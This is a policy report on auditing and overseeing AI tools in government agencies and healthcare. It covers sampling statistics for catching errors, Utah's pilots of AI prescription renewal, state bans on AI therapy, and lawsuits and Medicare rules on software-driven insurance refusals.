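The agency could spend the same 33 hours differently. Suppose 200 of the drafts mention a medicine, a sum of money or a deadline, and these contain 40 of the 50 errors. Reviewers could spend six minutes on each of these and one minute on each of the other 800. If they catch 70% of the errors in the longer reviews and 10% in the shorter ones, they catch 29 errors, and 21 go out instead of 35. Reviewers still read every draft, which matters in places where the law doesn't accept spot checks as human involvement.

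Improving the software may help even more. If a better prompt or a fixed template halves the error rate to 2.5%, the original two-minute review lets through about 18 errors a day. But reviewers may pay less attention when errors become rarer, so the agency should measure the catch rate again after the change.

### What a clean audit leaves open

To learn how many errors reviewers miss, the agency has to audit a random sample of the drafts they have approved. Suppose auditors check 300 and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all approved drafts were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be about 5% (0.99^300). The agency can therefore be reasonably confident only that the true rate is below about 1%, which could still mean ten faulty drafts a day if it approves 1,000 daily.

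If a random sample contains no errors, the highest plausible error rate, at 95% confidence, is roughly three divided by the sample size.

| Drafts checked, with no errors found | Error rate still plausible | Errors a day at 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30 |
| 300 | 1% | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 |

Penda audited 100 randomly chosen cases from the first version of AI Consult, could assess 99 of them, and found no unsafe advice. This was a good reason to continue testing, but with a sample that small, up to about 3% of the advice could still have been unsafe.

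An overall sample contains too few cases from small groups to measure their error rates well. If one letter in 20 is in Spanish, a sample of 300 will contain about 15 Spanish letters. Even if all 15 are correct, the error rate across all Spanish letters could be as high as 18%. An agency worried about translation or refusals needs a separate sample of each.

The calculation also assumes that auditors notice every error. If they catch only half, finding none in a sample of 300 is compatible with a true error rate of 2%. Auditors should therefore work from the original recording, message or file and take much longer than the reviewers did. Using another language model as the auditor would be cheaper, but its ratings might be too favorable. When Korom and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to rate the Penda visits, its ratings showed a 22% reduction in treatment errors, compared with 13% in the physicians'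 ratings.

Auditing approved drafts and planting test errors are more useful together. If 3.5% of approved drafts are faulty and reviewers catch 30% of planted errors, the tool's error rate before review is about 5% (3.5% divided by the 70% of errors that reviewers miss). An agency that knows all three rates can tell whether to fix the software or the review. If it knows only the error rate after review, it might retrain its reviewers when a bad software update caused the errors.

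### When to switch the tool off

An agency should decide before launch what thresholds would make it stop using the tool, because stopping will be harder once the staff savings are in the budget. The thresholds below are examples for a tool that drafts 1,000 letters a day, at an agency that will accept serious errors in no more than 1% of approved letters.

| What the agency finds | Threshold | What it does |
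|---|---|---|
| Serious errors in a monthly sample of 300 approved letters | Seven | Stops the tool and finds the cause |
| An adverse action that nobody judged | One | Stops that step, restores the benefit and looks for similar cases |
| Reviewers miss planted errors | More than half of 50 | Stops the tool until reviewers have more time or better information |
| Overrides drop suddenly | Half the usual rate | Investigates within a week |
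| The vendor changes the model | Any change | Repeats the tests before staff use the new version |

The threshold is seven errors, rather than the three the agency expects, because samples vary. A tool with a true error rate of 1% would reach seven by chance in about 3% of months, while a tool at 3% would reach it in about four months out of five. A lower threshold would catch a bad tool sooner but also stop a good one more often. For letters that can cause a family to lose its food benefits, a lower threshold is probably worth the extra false alarms. The reviewers in the example, who catch 30% of errors, would fail the test of planted errors straight away.

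Random samples can miss rare but severe mistakes, so the agency also needs to hear from the people affected. Claimants know when a record belongs to someone else. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban suggest using appeals and customer service calls to find problems that staff can't see. They also recommend dashboards that would show, for example, a surge in one type of notice. Whenever someone complains about an AI-drafted letter, the agency should check other letters for the same fault.

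Someone must have the authority to stop the tool, which the head of collections in Michigan lacked, and the office must be able to work without it. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want staff to be able to return quickly to a process run entirely by people. When an agency can't review the software's output in time, they suggest it consider presuming that claimants qualify, so that claimants aren't harmed by the delay. An agency can keep its staff in practice by giving them a random share of cases without AI. Those cases would also allow a fair comparison of work done with and without the tool, like the one in Colorado, which showed that adjudicators did just as well without it.

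## Diagnosis, prescribing and therapy without a clinician

A reviewer can catch an error only if she sees the case before the software's output affects the patient. Utah is testing whether some medical decisions can be made without a reviewer. Software from Doctronic, a New York health company, recommends renewals of common prescriptions there, and the state plans to stop having a doctor approve each one first. Illinois and Nevada, by contrast, have banned AI therapy. Federal oversight depends largely on whether the law treats such software as a medical device.

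### When advice to a doctor becomes a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In 2016, Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions, as Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains. The software must meet four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
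2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's record or a treatment guideline.
3. It gives a health professional support or recommendations on preventing, diagnosing or treating illness.
4. It lets that professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of the four stays under the device rules, according to Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software*.

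The fourth condition matters most for generative AI. If a program advises halving a dose and shows the doctor the patient's latest kidney test and the guideline that calls for the change, she can read both and reach her own conclusion. But if a language model reads a patient's whole record and answers "probably lymphoma", she can't check the answer the same way, because the model's written reasons may not be what produced it.

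A developer could reply that the "basis" means the medical evidence, not the model's inner workings, so links to the record and the guideline should be enough. That seems reasonable for a narrow recommendation such as the halved dose. For the lymphoma answer, links can't show what the model left out, so the doctor would still be relying on the model.

The FDA revised its guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026, without seeking public comment, according to the National Law Review. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it offered a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore no longer have to add poor alternatives to a good recommendation. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*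 (2026) calls the change "a bit confusing", because the guidance still says that a specific treatment directive fails the third condition. The revision isn't a fundamental move towards deregulation, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). The fourth condition is in the statute, so guidance can't remove it.

The exemption covers advice to professionals, so software that questions a patient and sends a prescription to the pharmacy doesn't qualify. The FDA has avoided the separate question of whether such software is a medical device. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* reports that in January the agency declined to comment and said the matter was outside its purview. By July it had signalled that it didn't plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill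 prescriptions?* (2026). Utah can waive only its own rules, so the FDA could still act against its pilots if it changed its mind.

The Healthy Technology Act, a bill introduced in Congress in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs if the state authorised it and the FDA had cleared or approved the product.

### How Utah's prescription renewals work

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend a state rule for one company for up to 12 months if the agency that regulates the profession agrees. The office's contract with Doctronic, published as *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), dates from October 2025. The state announced the pilot in January 2026.

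The software can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a drug or change a dose. The list began with about 190 drugs for conditions such as high blood pressure, asthma and depression, and excluded controlled substances and injectables. Doctronic charges $4 per renewal. A request goes through four steps:

1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old label.
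2. The software checks her prescription against Surescripts, a network with records of dispensed drugs. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a doctor takes over.
3. It asks her what the drug is for, whether it works, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a doctor.

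The contract reduces the doctors' role in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone |
| 3 | Everyone later | 5–10% of renewals each month |

In phase 1 the software makes recommendations, which is an amber use. From phase 2 it makes automated decisions, which is a red use. A doctor still reads every case in phase 2, but the decisions count as automated because a patient may have taken the tablets for days by then.

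The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes a later change that makes phase 1 stricter. Each group of medicines now needs 250 filled prescriptions before the office will consider moving it to phase 2. Under the original rule, 250 renewals of allergy tablets could have made blood thinners eligible for phase 2. Even if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 1.2%.

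### What the first five months showed

The state published results in May, while the pilot was still in phase 1. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. It passed the other 28% to a doctor, who found 31% of these referrals overcautious. Out of 1,000 requests, that is roughly 655 renewal recommendations the doctor agreed with, 65 the doctor did not agree with, and 280 referrals, of which the doctor found 87 overcautious.

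| What the software did | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal (720) | 655 | 65, where the doctor wanted more information |
| Passed the case to a doctor (280) | 193 | 87, where the doctor saw no need |

Without the doctors' review, about 65 of every 1,000 requests would have produced a prescription that a doctor wanted to hold back, for example until a laboratory result arrived. Most of these prescriptions would probably have done little harm. An earlier status report, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, says that Doctronic rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk" and that the office knew of no serious safety incident. *Healthcare AI*, the State of Utah's slides for its medical board, reports that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other.

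However, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* points out that the reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. They also judged each case from the information the software had gathered. If it never asked a patient about fainting, two reviewers could agree with the software and with each other, and all three could be wrong. The state has since begun an independent evaluation, which would be most useful if its doctors interviewed some of the patients themselves.

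Doctronic's contract lists agreement with doctors as a benchmark but doesn't set a figure for it. Utah was stricter with Legion Health, whose software renews prescriptions for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce requires more than 98% agreement on Legion's first 250 requests and more than 99% on the next 1,000. Doctronic's 91% would fall well short, although the two pilots may count agreement differently.

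The office also acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet, because it had scheduled most measures of patient outcomes for later phases. That order protects patients at first, but the state may have to decide whether to stop requiring doctors' prior approval before it knows what patients gain.

### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the system was live. In April it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The board argued that a doctor must reassess the patient for every refill, and that patients who keep refilling without assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, gave the example of a patient who mentions a headache or a rash when she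 comes in for a renewal, and a clinician has to work out whether the drug caused it.

The state refused the next day, replying in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. The reply answers the worry about phase 1 but not the board's concern about refills without assessment, which applies mainly to later phases.

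The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy gave a fuller answer in May, in its *Policy Memorandum* (2026). It conceded that a pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood tests, blood pressure or new diagnoses, and that the missing information matters most for chronic illness, which the pilot treats. But it argued that ordinary renewals often rely on little more than the pharmacy record. A covering doctor may work through a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and in most states a pharmacist can give an emergency refill from dispensing records alone.

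The office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's medical record or provide a free video visit. It decided that the company should only recommend these options and record why patients decline them. One reason was that the drug list already excluded the medicines for which a full record would matter most.

The same memo weakens that reason. It proposed that Doctronic have laboratory results on file for patients taking any of four drugs on the list: the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, and the diuretic chlorthalidone, which treats high blood pressure. Chlorthalidone can lower a patient's sodium or potassium to dangerous levels before she feels ill, so she could answer every question honestly and still need a blood test. The board was right about these drugs, and the office largely accepted its point by asking for tests and doctor's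 visits. The state has since removed two drugs, flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative in some headache medicines.

The board's claim that each refill needs a full reassessment is harder to accept as a rule for all drugs. Someone who has taken the same allergy tablet for ten years probably doesn't need a doctor to reconsider it every 90 days, and many doctors wouldn't reconsider it that often.

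### Who answers for a bad renewal

A patient harmed by a renewal can still sue, because the contract waives only the state's own enforcement. Companies in Utah's program must also have malpractice insurance that covers the AI, or insure themselves. But Doctronic's public terms of service claimed that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and limited each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. In a May memo, the office proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and lifting the limit for renewals. The office now states in its FAQ that companies in the program may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

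Each renewal goes out under a licensed doctor's name. The FAQ says the licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", but in Doctronic's contract the licensing division promised not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct against a doctor whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. After phase 1, the named prescriber may therefore be someone who never saw the case and whom the division has agreed not to discipline for it. That doctor bears much less responsibility than one who signs an AI-drafted note after seeing the patient.

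TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello, a health law scholar at Stanford, also found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. She warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes major changes to an approved tool with less scrutiny than the original version received.

### From renewals to new prescriptions

Utah's program has grown beyond renewals. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more pilots that the state announced on October 5, 2026. August AI will renew prescriptions for stable adults. Expect Fitness will use questionnaires to assign diagnosis codes and draft exercise plans for women with pelvic floor problems. Physical therapists will review the plans at first. Nolla Health goes furthest, with software that diagnoses acne and writes the initial prescription.

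Patients scan their faces with Nolla's app and enter their medical history. The software grades the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a doctor will review the first 100 patients' prescriptions before they go out and the next 400 patients' prescriptions in weekly checks after they go out. From then on, a doctor will check at least 10% of prescriptions each month.

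Nolla reviews fewer cases in advance than Doctronic, though starting a drug usually takes more judgment than continuing one. Its errors would do less harm, which partly makes up for the lighter review, since the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling. But doctors advise against some acne creams in pregnancy, so the software has to ask about pregnancy every time. Nolla met the medical board before being approved, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will also assess new applicants to the state's program.

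Other states may follow. Arizona, Delaware and Texas run similar programs for testing products under relaxed rules, according to Hooper Lundy. In January, Doctronic was in talks with officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri.

### State bans on AI therapy

Nevada's AB 406, passed in 2025, prohibits AI systems from providing mental or behavioral health care or claiming that they can. Therapists may use AI only for administrative work and must independently review its output, according to a summary by the Kansas Behavioral Sciences Regulatory Board. Fines can reach $15,000.

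Illinois passed a similar law in August 2025, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation. Therapists there may not let AI talk to clients in a therapeutic role or make therapeutic decisions on its own. AI may draft a treatment plan if a licensed professional reviews and approves it. The colours in this report separate drafting from deciding in much the same way.

Other states regulate what companies tell users instead of banning the service. Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI and bars companies from selling users' data. California's AB 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from suggesting that a licensed health professional is giving the advice.

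The best evidence against a complete ban is a trial of Therabot, a chatbot developed at Dartmouth. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 210 adults to use it for four weeks or to wait. Symptoms fell by 51% on average among users with depression, considerably more than in the waiting group. But the waiting group is a weak comparison because its members knew they were waiting for treatment. Staff also monitored Therabot's messages and could step in, so the trial is better evidence for supervised chatbots than for unsupervised ones.

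Therapy also differs from a prescription renewal in ways that justify more caution. A renewal ends in one of two outcomes, which a doctor can check against a list. A therapy conversation can turn to any subject, and a single bad reply to someone thinking of suicide may do irreversible harm. Legion's renewal software has to pass a patient to a clinician as soon as it detects suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy. A therapy chatbot that did the same would hand over many of the people who most needed help, so a clinician would have to be available to see them.

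A ban also has drawbacks. People who can't find or afford a therapist may turn to a general chatbot that isn't offered as therapy and that nobody has tested for that use. A state could learn more by exempting closely supervised trials from its ban.

### Written cases and real patients

AI does best on written cases. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises in which the solver asks questions and orders tests step by step. Microsoft's system diagnosed up to 85.5% correctly, while 21 experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors couldn't use search engines or consult colleagues, and few of them would normally handle such rare diseases alone. The results show that a model can reason well from facts someone has recorded, but not that it would get those facts from a frightened patient or notice that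 she looks ill.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025) gave medical scenarios to 1,298 people in the UK and asked them to identify the condition and decide where to seek help. The language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than a group using their usual methods. Users left out details or didn't pick the right suggestion from the answer. Newer models may ask better questions, but developers would have to show this with real users.

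Doctronic compared its software with doctors in 500 urgent-care video visits, which is closer to practice. The leading diagnosis matched in 81% of cases and the treatment plan in 99.2%. Treatment plans can match even when diagnoses differ, since many minor illnesses call for the same treatment. But company founders co-wrote the study, and a match doesn't prove that either side was right. The study also covered urgent care, while Utah's pilot renews long-term treatment.

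| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Written cases | Whether the model reasons well from complete facts | Whether it would obtain those facts |
| Members of the public acting out scenarios | Whether people can use the advice | How people behave when they are really ill |
| Comparison with doctors' past visits | How often the two agree | Which was right, and what happened to the patient |
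| Live use with a doctor approving each case | Which errors doctors notice | Errors that doctors share or can't see |
| Live use without prior approval, with patients assigned at random | Whether patients do better or worse | Rare harms, unless the trial is very large |

Utah's results so far belong in the fourth row. The large Nairobi study of AI Consult doesn't fill the last row, because clinicians made every decision.

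### The arguments for and against leaving the doctor out

The case for autonomous AI is strongest when the patient would otherwise get no treatment. Suppose a man in rural Utah runs out of blood-pressure tablets after his doctor retires, and the next appointment for a new patient is six weeks away. Even an imperfect automated renewal is probably safer than six weeks without tablets. The office's memo cites an estimate that 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. Preliminary figures from the Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review show that the number of primary care doctors per person fell by 14% between 2020 and 2024. Doctronic charges $4 for an automated renewal and $39 for a video visit with one of its doctors.

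The memo also cites an estimate that 125,000 Americans die each year because they don't take their medicines as prescribed. That figure is a poor guide to what AI renewals could achieve, because many people stop taking a drug over its price or side effects, or forget to take it.

Supporters can also argue that involving a doctor sometimes makes decisions less accurate. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* by Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), access to GPT-4 barely raised doctors' scores on written cases, but GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than doctors without it. If that pattern held in clinics, requiring a doctor to decide with the model's help would be less accurate than letting the model decide alone.

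It may not hold there, because someone had already selected and written down the facts in those cases. Reviewing a renewal is also a different job, because the doctor has to notice when a fact is missing. In Utah, reviewers wanted more information in 9% of the cases that the software was ready to approve.

The strongest argument against autonomy is that an error may go unnoticed. If the software renews chlorthalidone for a woman whose potassium is falling, she has no reason to complain, because she got what she asked for. If she later collapses, the hospital may never connect the collapse with the renewal. Spot checks could easily miss her case too. At 10,000 renewals a month, a 5% sample would leave 9,500 that no doctor had read.

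### Which tasks could leave red

A task without a clinician starts as red. It becomes a candidate for amber if all of these are true:

- The law allows it, or a regulator has authorised a trial.
- A written protocol covers nearly every case, and the software hands over the rest.
- The software can get the facts that decide the case without a physical examination, and any blood test it needs is recent and on file.
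- The likely harm from a wrong answer is mild, and someone can undo it.
- The software can approve treatment or call a doctor, but can't refuse a patient by itself.
- A named clinician or company is answerable for errors and can't sign that away.

Utah's AI office follows a similar rule: it is less willing to test a use the more damage a wrong answer could do and the harder that damage would be to undo. The conditions give these results for the examples here.

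| Task without a clinician | Can the software get the facts? | Likely harm from an error | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewing a long-used allergy tablet | Mostly, from the patient and pharmacy records | Mild | Candidate for amber |
| Prescribing a cream for mild acne | Mostly, from photographs and questions | Usually sore or dry skin | Candidate for amber |
| Renewing chlorthalidone with no recent blood test | No | Serious, and possibly without warning | Red |
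| Explaining months of tiredness and weight loss | No, since this needs an examination and tests | A missed cancer | Red |
| Treating someone who may be suicidal | Only what the person discloses | Death | Red |

A drug that is a candidate for renewal without a clinician still has to be tested before the change is made. For allergy tablets, the state could have independent doctors with full records recheck a sample of the renewals, including some that both the software and the company's reviewers approved. It could then randomly offer eligible patients either an AI renewal or the usual route, and compare missed doses, side effects and urgent visits after six months. Blood-pressure drugs such as chlorthalidone would need their own trial, with blood tests, because good results for allergy tablets wouldn't show that the software was safe for them.

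## Automated refusals to pay for care

When an insurer refuses to pay, the doctor may still offer the treatment, but many patients can't afford it and go without. Automated refusals to pay can therefore harm patients in much the same way as automated refusals of care. Two large American insurers, UnitedHealth and Cigna, face lawsuits over whether they let software make these refusals. In January 2026, Medicare, the federal insurance program for people aged 65 and over and some disabled people, began its own experiment with using software in payment decisions.

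### From request to refusal

An insurer can review care in advance, through prior authorization, or afterwards, when the clinic sends a claim. When a doctor requests a scan for the man who was tired and losing weight, the insurer first checks that he is covered and that the request is complete. It then compares the request with its coverage criteria, such as the symptoms that justify a scan. If the request doesn't clearly meet them, a nurse or physician should read his records before the insurer answers. The patient or his doctor can appeal a refusal, perhaps with an AI-drafted letter.

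| What the software does | Example | Colour |
|---|---|---|
| Approves | Finds the weight loss in the note and authorises payment | Amber, with regular sampling |
| Routes | Finds no reason for the scan and puts the request in a nurse's queue | Amber, because waiting can harm the patient |
| Recommends refusal | Tells a physician that the request fails the criteria | Amber, if the physician reads the records |
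| Refuses | Sends the refusal letter without a person having judged the case | Red |

A language model can also summarise the records for the insurer's physician and draft the refusal. The summary carries the same risk of omissions as other summaries.

Of the tools in the two lawsuits, UnitedHealth's nH Predict makes statistical predictions and Cigna's PxDx matches codes. Neither is generative, so they are evidence about how insurers use software's answers, not about how often language models make mistakes. Insurers may be planning to use AI more widely. *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, published in HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers, describes patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries. The filings cover software that could write requests, approve or refuse them, appeal the refusals and review the appeals, but they don't show that the companies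 use it.

### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home, by comparing her with earlier patients. The lawsuit concerns its use in Medicare Advantage, the private plans that people can choose instead of traditional Medicare.

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in 2023, patients and families allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the program to refuse care in breach of their insurance agreements (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery*, 2026). They also alleged that patients won more than 90% of their appeals, but that only about 0.2% of policyholders appealed. UnitedHealth has said that the program helps staff and families plan care and doesn't make coverage decisions.

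In February 2025 the judge let some of the claims proceed, according to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*. UnitedHealth's plan documents said that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the surviving claims concern whether the company kept that promise, according to Becker's *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*. On that theory, UnitedHealth could have breached the contract by letting a prediction take the physician's place, even if the prediction was accurate.

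UnitedHealth asked the court to limit the first stage of evidence-gathering to whether the program had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases, but the judge refused. In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered the company to hand over a broad set of documents about its AI-driven claims processes, according to ArentFox Schiff's *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*. These orders give the plaintiffs access to evidence but don't show that their allegations are true.

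The case has not reached trial. In May the court reset the deadlines for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). By August the two sides were arguing over damages. The plaintiffs want to use the amount they overpaid for their insurance as one measure of damages (*Plaintiffs’ Response to Motion to Amend*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to add a "filed-rate" defence, which generally stops courts from questioning prices that a company has filed with a regulator.

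### Cigna's PxDx

PxDx, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", checks whether Cigna covers the procedure on a claim for the diagnosis listed. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, reported in 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used this method to refuse more than 300,000 claims in two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*.

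Issuing 300,000 refusals at 1.2 seconds each takes 100 hours. Spending two minutes on each would take 10,000 hours, or about two months of full-time work for 30 doctors. ProPublica based its figures on company documents, and no court has made a finding on them.

The plaintiffs in *Kisting-Leung v. Cigna* allege that the company rejected claims automatically, without the individual examination that California law required (summarised in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*). They also say that Cigna falsely promised in its policies that a medical director would decide whether care was necessary. Cigna called ProPublica's article "misleading and inflammatory" and argued that the lawsuits are based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when the company uses it. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an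 "algorithm".

Cigna's best argument is probably that some claims need little reading. A doctor could decide a claim in seconds if it only requires checking whether a code is on a list. But the clinic may have entered the wrong code, or the patient may be an exception to the list. The software could send the clinic a request for the missing diagnosis instead of refusing the claim straight away. This would be less work for both sides than an appeal.

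In March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd dismissed the claims for unpaid benefits but allowed the plaintiffs to amend them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025). The plaintiffs had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment, as Thomson Reuters' *Challenge to Use of Automated Algorithm in Benefit Decisions Allowed to Proceed* explains. Other claims survived, including some for breach of fiduciary duty, the duty to run a health plan in its members' interests. The judge considered only whether the allegations were legally plausible, not whether they were true.

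Courthouse News reported that he also dismissed the claims of three plaintiffs because, according to Cigna, PxDx had never evaluated their bills. One was Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose name is still on the case. Patients can't tell whether software was involved if the refusal letter doesn't name the method, so insurers should have to disclose it.

By August 2026, two named plaintiffs remained. They and Cigna asked for more time in their *Joint Stipulation* (2026). Under the existing timetable, arguments over class certification would run until February 2027.

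### What the rules require of the person who refuses

The main American rules let software approve payment, but only a qualified person may refuse it on medical grounds. The rules differ in what that person must do, and only some would clearly prohibit signing refusals in bulk.

| Rule | Limit on the software | What the person must do | Would 1.2 seconds be enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare Advantage rules | Can't replace an assessment of the patient's own circumstances | A physician or other professional with relevant expertise reviews the refusal | Doubtful |
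| California's SB 1120 | Can't deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity | A licensed, competent professional considers the doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances | Almost never |
| Washington's SB 5395 | Can't be the sole basis for a refusal | A licensed practitioner makes the decision | Arguable |
| Texas's SB 815 | Can't make a refusal, even in part | Decides without the software having made any part of the refusal | No, if the software worked out the refusal |
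| Arizona's HB 2175 | Can't be the only thing the reviewer relies on | A medical director reviews each refusal individually and uses independent judgment | No |

No court has applied these rules to a refusal signed in 1.2 seconds, so the last column is an interpretation. The weakest wording bans using AI as the "sole basis" for a refusal, which is how Artificer Health's blog post *The Federal AI Prior Authorization Paradox* describes Washington's law. An insurer could argue that a doctor's signature is a second basis, much as an agency might under a literal reading of the GDPR's "solely". The requirement that the practitioner make the decision weakens this argument, but only if a court finds that signing a refusal without reading the case is not making a decision.

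The California and Arizona laws leave less room for this argument because they describe the work a reviewing doctor must do. A doctor who has not opened a patient's history can't have considered it. California's SB 1120 also covers software tools other than AI, so an insurer couldn't avoid it by denying that its code-matching software is an algorithm. The law took effect in January 2025, so it did not apply to the refusals that ProPublica described.

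SB 1120's ban on delay could also matter for how software routes requests. If software puts a request in a slow queue because it predicts the care is unnecessary, the patient may wait weeks without a refusal to appeal.

Federal guidance from 2024 covers predictions like those of nH Predict. A Medicare Advantage plan may use software to predict how long a patient will stay in a nursing home, but it can't end her coverage on that prediction alone and has to look at her current condition first.

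The state laws generally don't apply to Medicare Advantage plans or to employers that pay their workers' medical claims themselves. *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), from the health policy research group KFF, surveys the federal and state protections as Congress considers its own AI legislation.

### Medicare pays companies from the savings

Traditional Medicare has rarely required approval in advance. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model changed this for a short list of procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The list includes steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, chose one technology company for each state and plans to test the model for six years.

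A doctor can ask for approval before treating the patient, or treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. Medicare's regular claims contractors then pay or refuse the claim based on the company's decision, according to GAO's *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a legal decision by Congress's audit agency. The doctor can resubmit a refused request any number of times and ask to discuss it with another clinician. Refused claims can be appealed.

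The regular contractors receive the cost of their reviews. The WISeR companies instead receive a share of the spending they avert, so they earn nothing from an approval. CMS has three safeguards against wrongful refusals:

- A licensed clinician must make the final decision on every refusal.
- The company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins an appeal.
- Low scores for speed and accuracy reduce the company's pay.

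That reduction is only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, obtained by suing CMS. Suppose a company earns 10% of the price of each service it refuses. If it issues 1,000 final refusals of $5,000 services, it earns $500,000. If 300 of those refusals were wrong but only 40 patients appeal and win, it gives back $20,000. A 10% reduction for poor quality takes another $48,000. The company keeps $432,000, including most of its payment for the 260 wrong refusals that nobody reversed. The company's 10% share is invented, but the pattern would be the same with a different share. A fixed fee per review would remove the incentive to refuse care.

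CMS can also withhold payment. *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (Hanson, 2026) reports that CMS threatened to do so in February, when the Ohio company, Innovaccer, missed an extended deadline for opening its online portal. CMS wrote to four of the six companies in the first three months. The New Jersey company had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, although the limit was three days. The Arizona company had sent no decision letters. CMS told the Washington company that its "denial patterns" raised questions and that some of its letters were blank or incomplete.

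The companies that replied mostly blamed the rushed start. The company handling Arizona said its faults were technical and had not affected clinical review. Innovaccer had warned CMS before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready. This was a sensible fallback, since Medicare bore the cost instead of patients. Doctors in Ohio nevertheless complained in March that long waits for an answer had left patients in pain.

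### What the first year's figures show

Becker's *31 House Democrats press CMS on Medicare prior authorization pilot* reports that CMS had not published comprehensive data by the summer of 2026, when the lawmakers asked for it. The available figures come from leaks, lawsuits and outside researchers.

| Measure | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Requests approved in Texas, early 2026 | 62% at first, 84% after a physician's review | One state, soon after launch |
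| Decisions in Washington that were approvals, to March 30 | 47% | May count resubmitted requests more than once |
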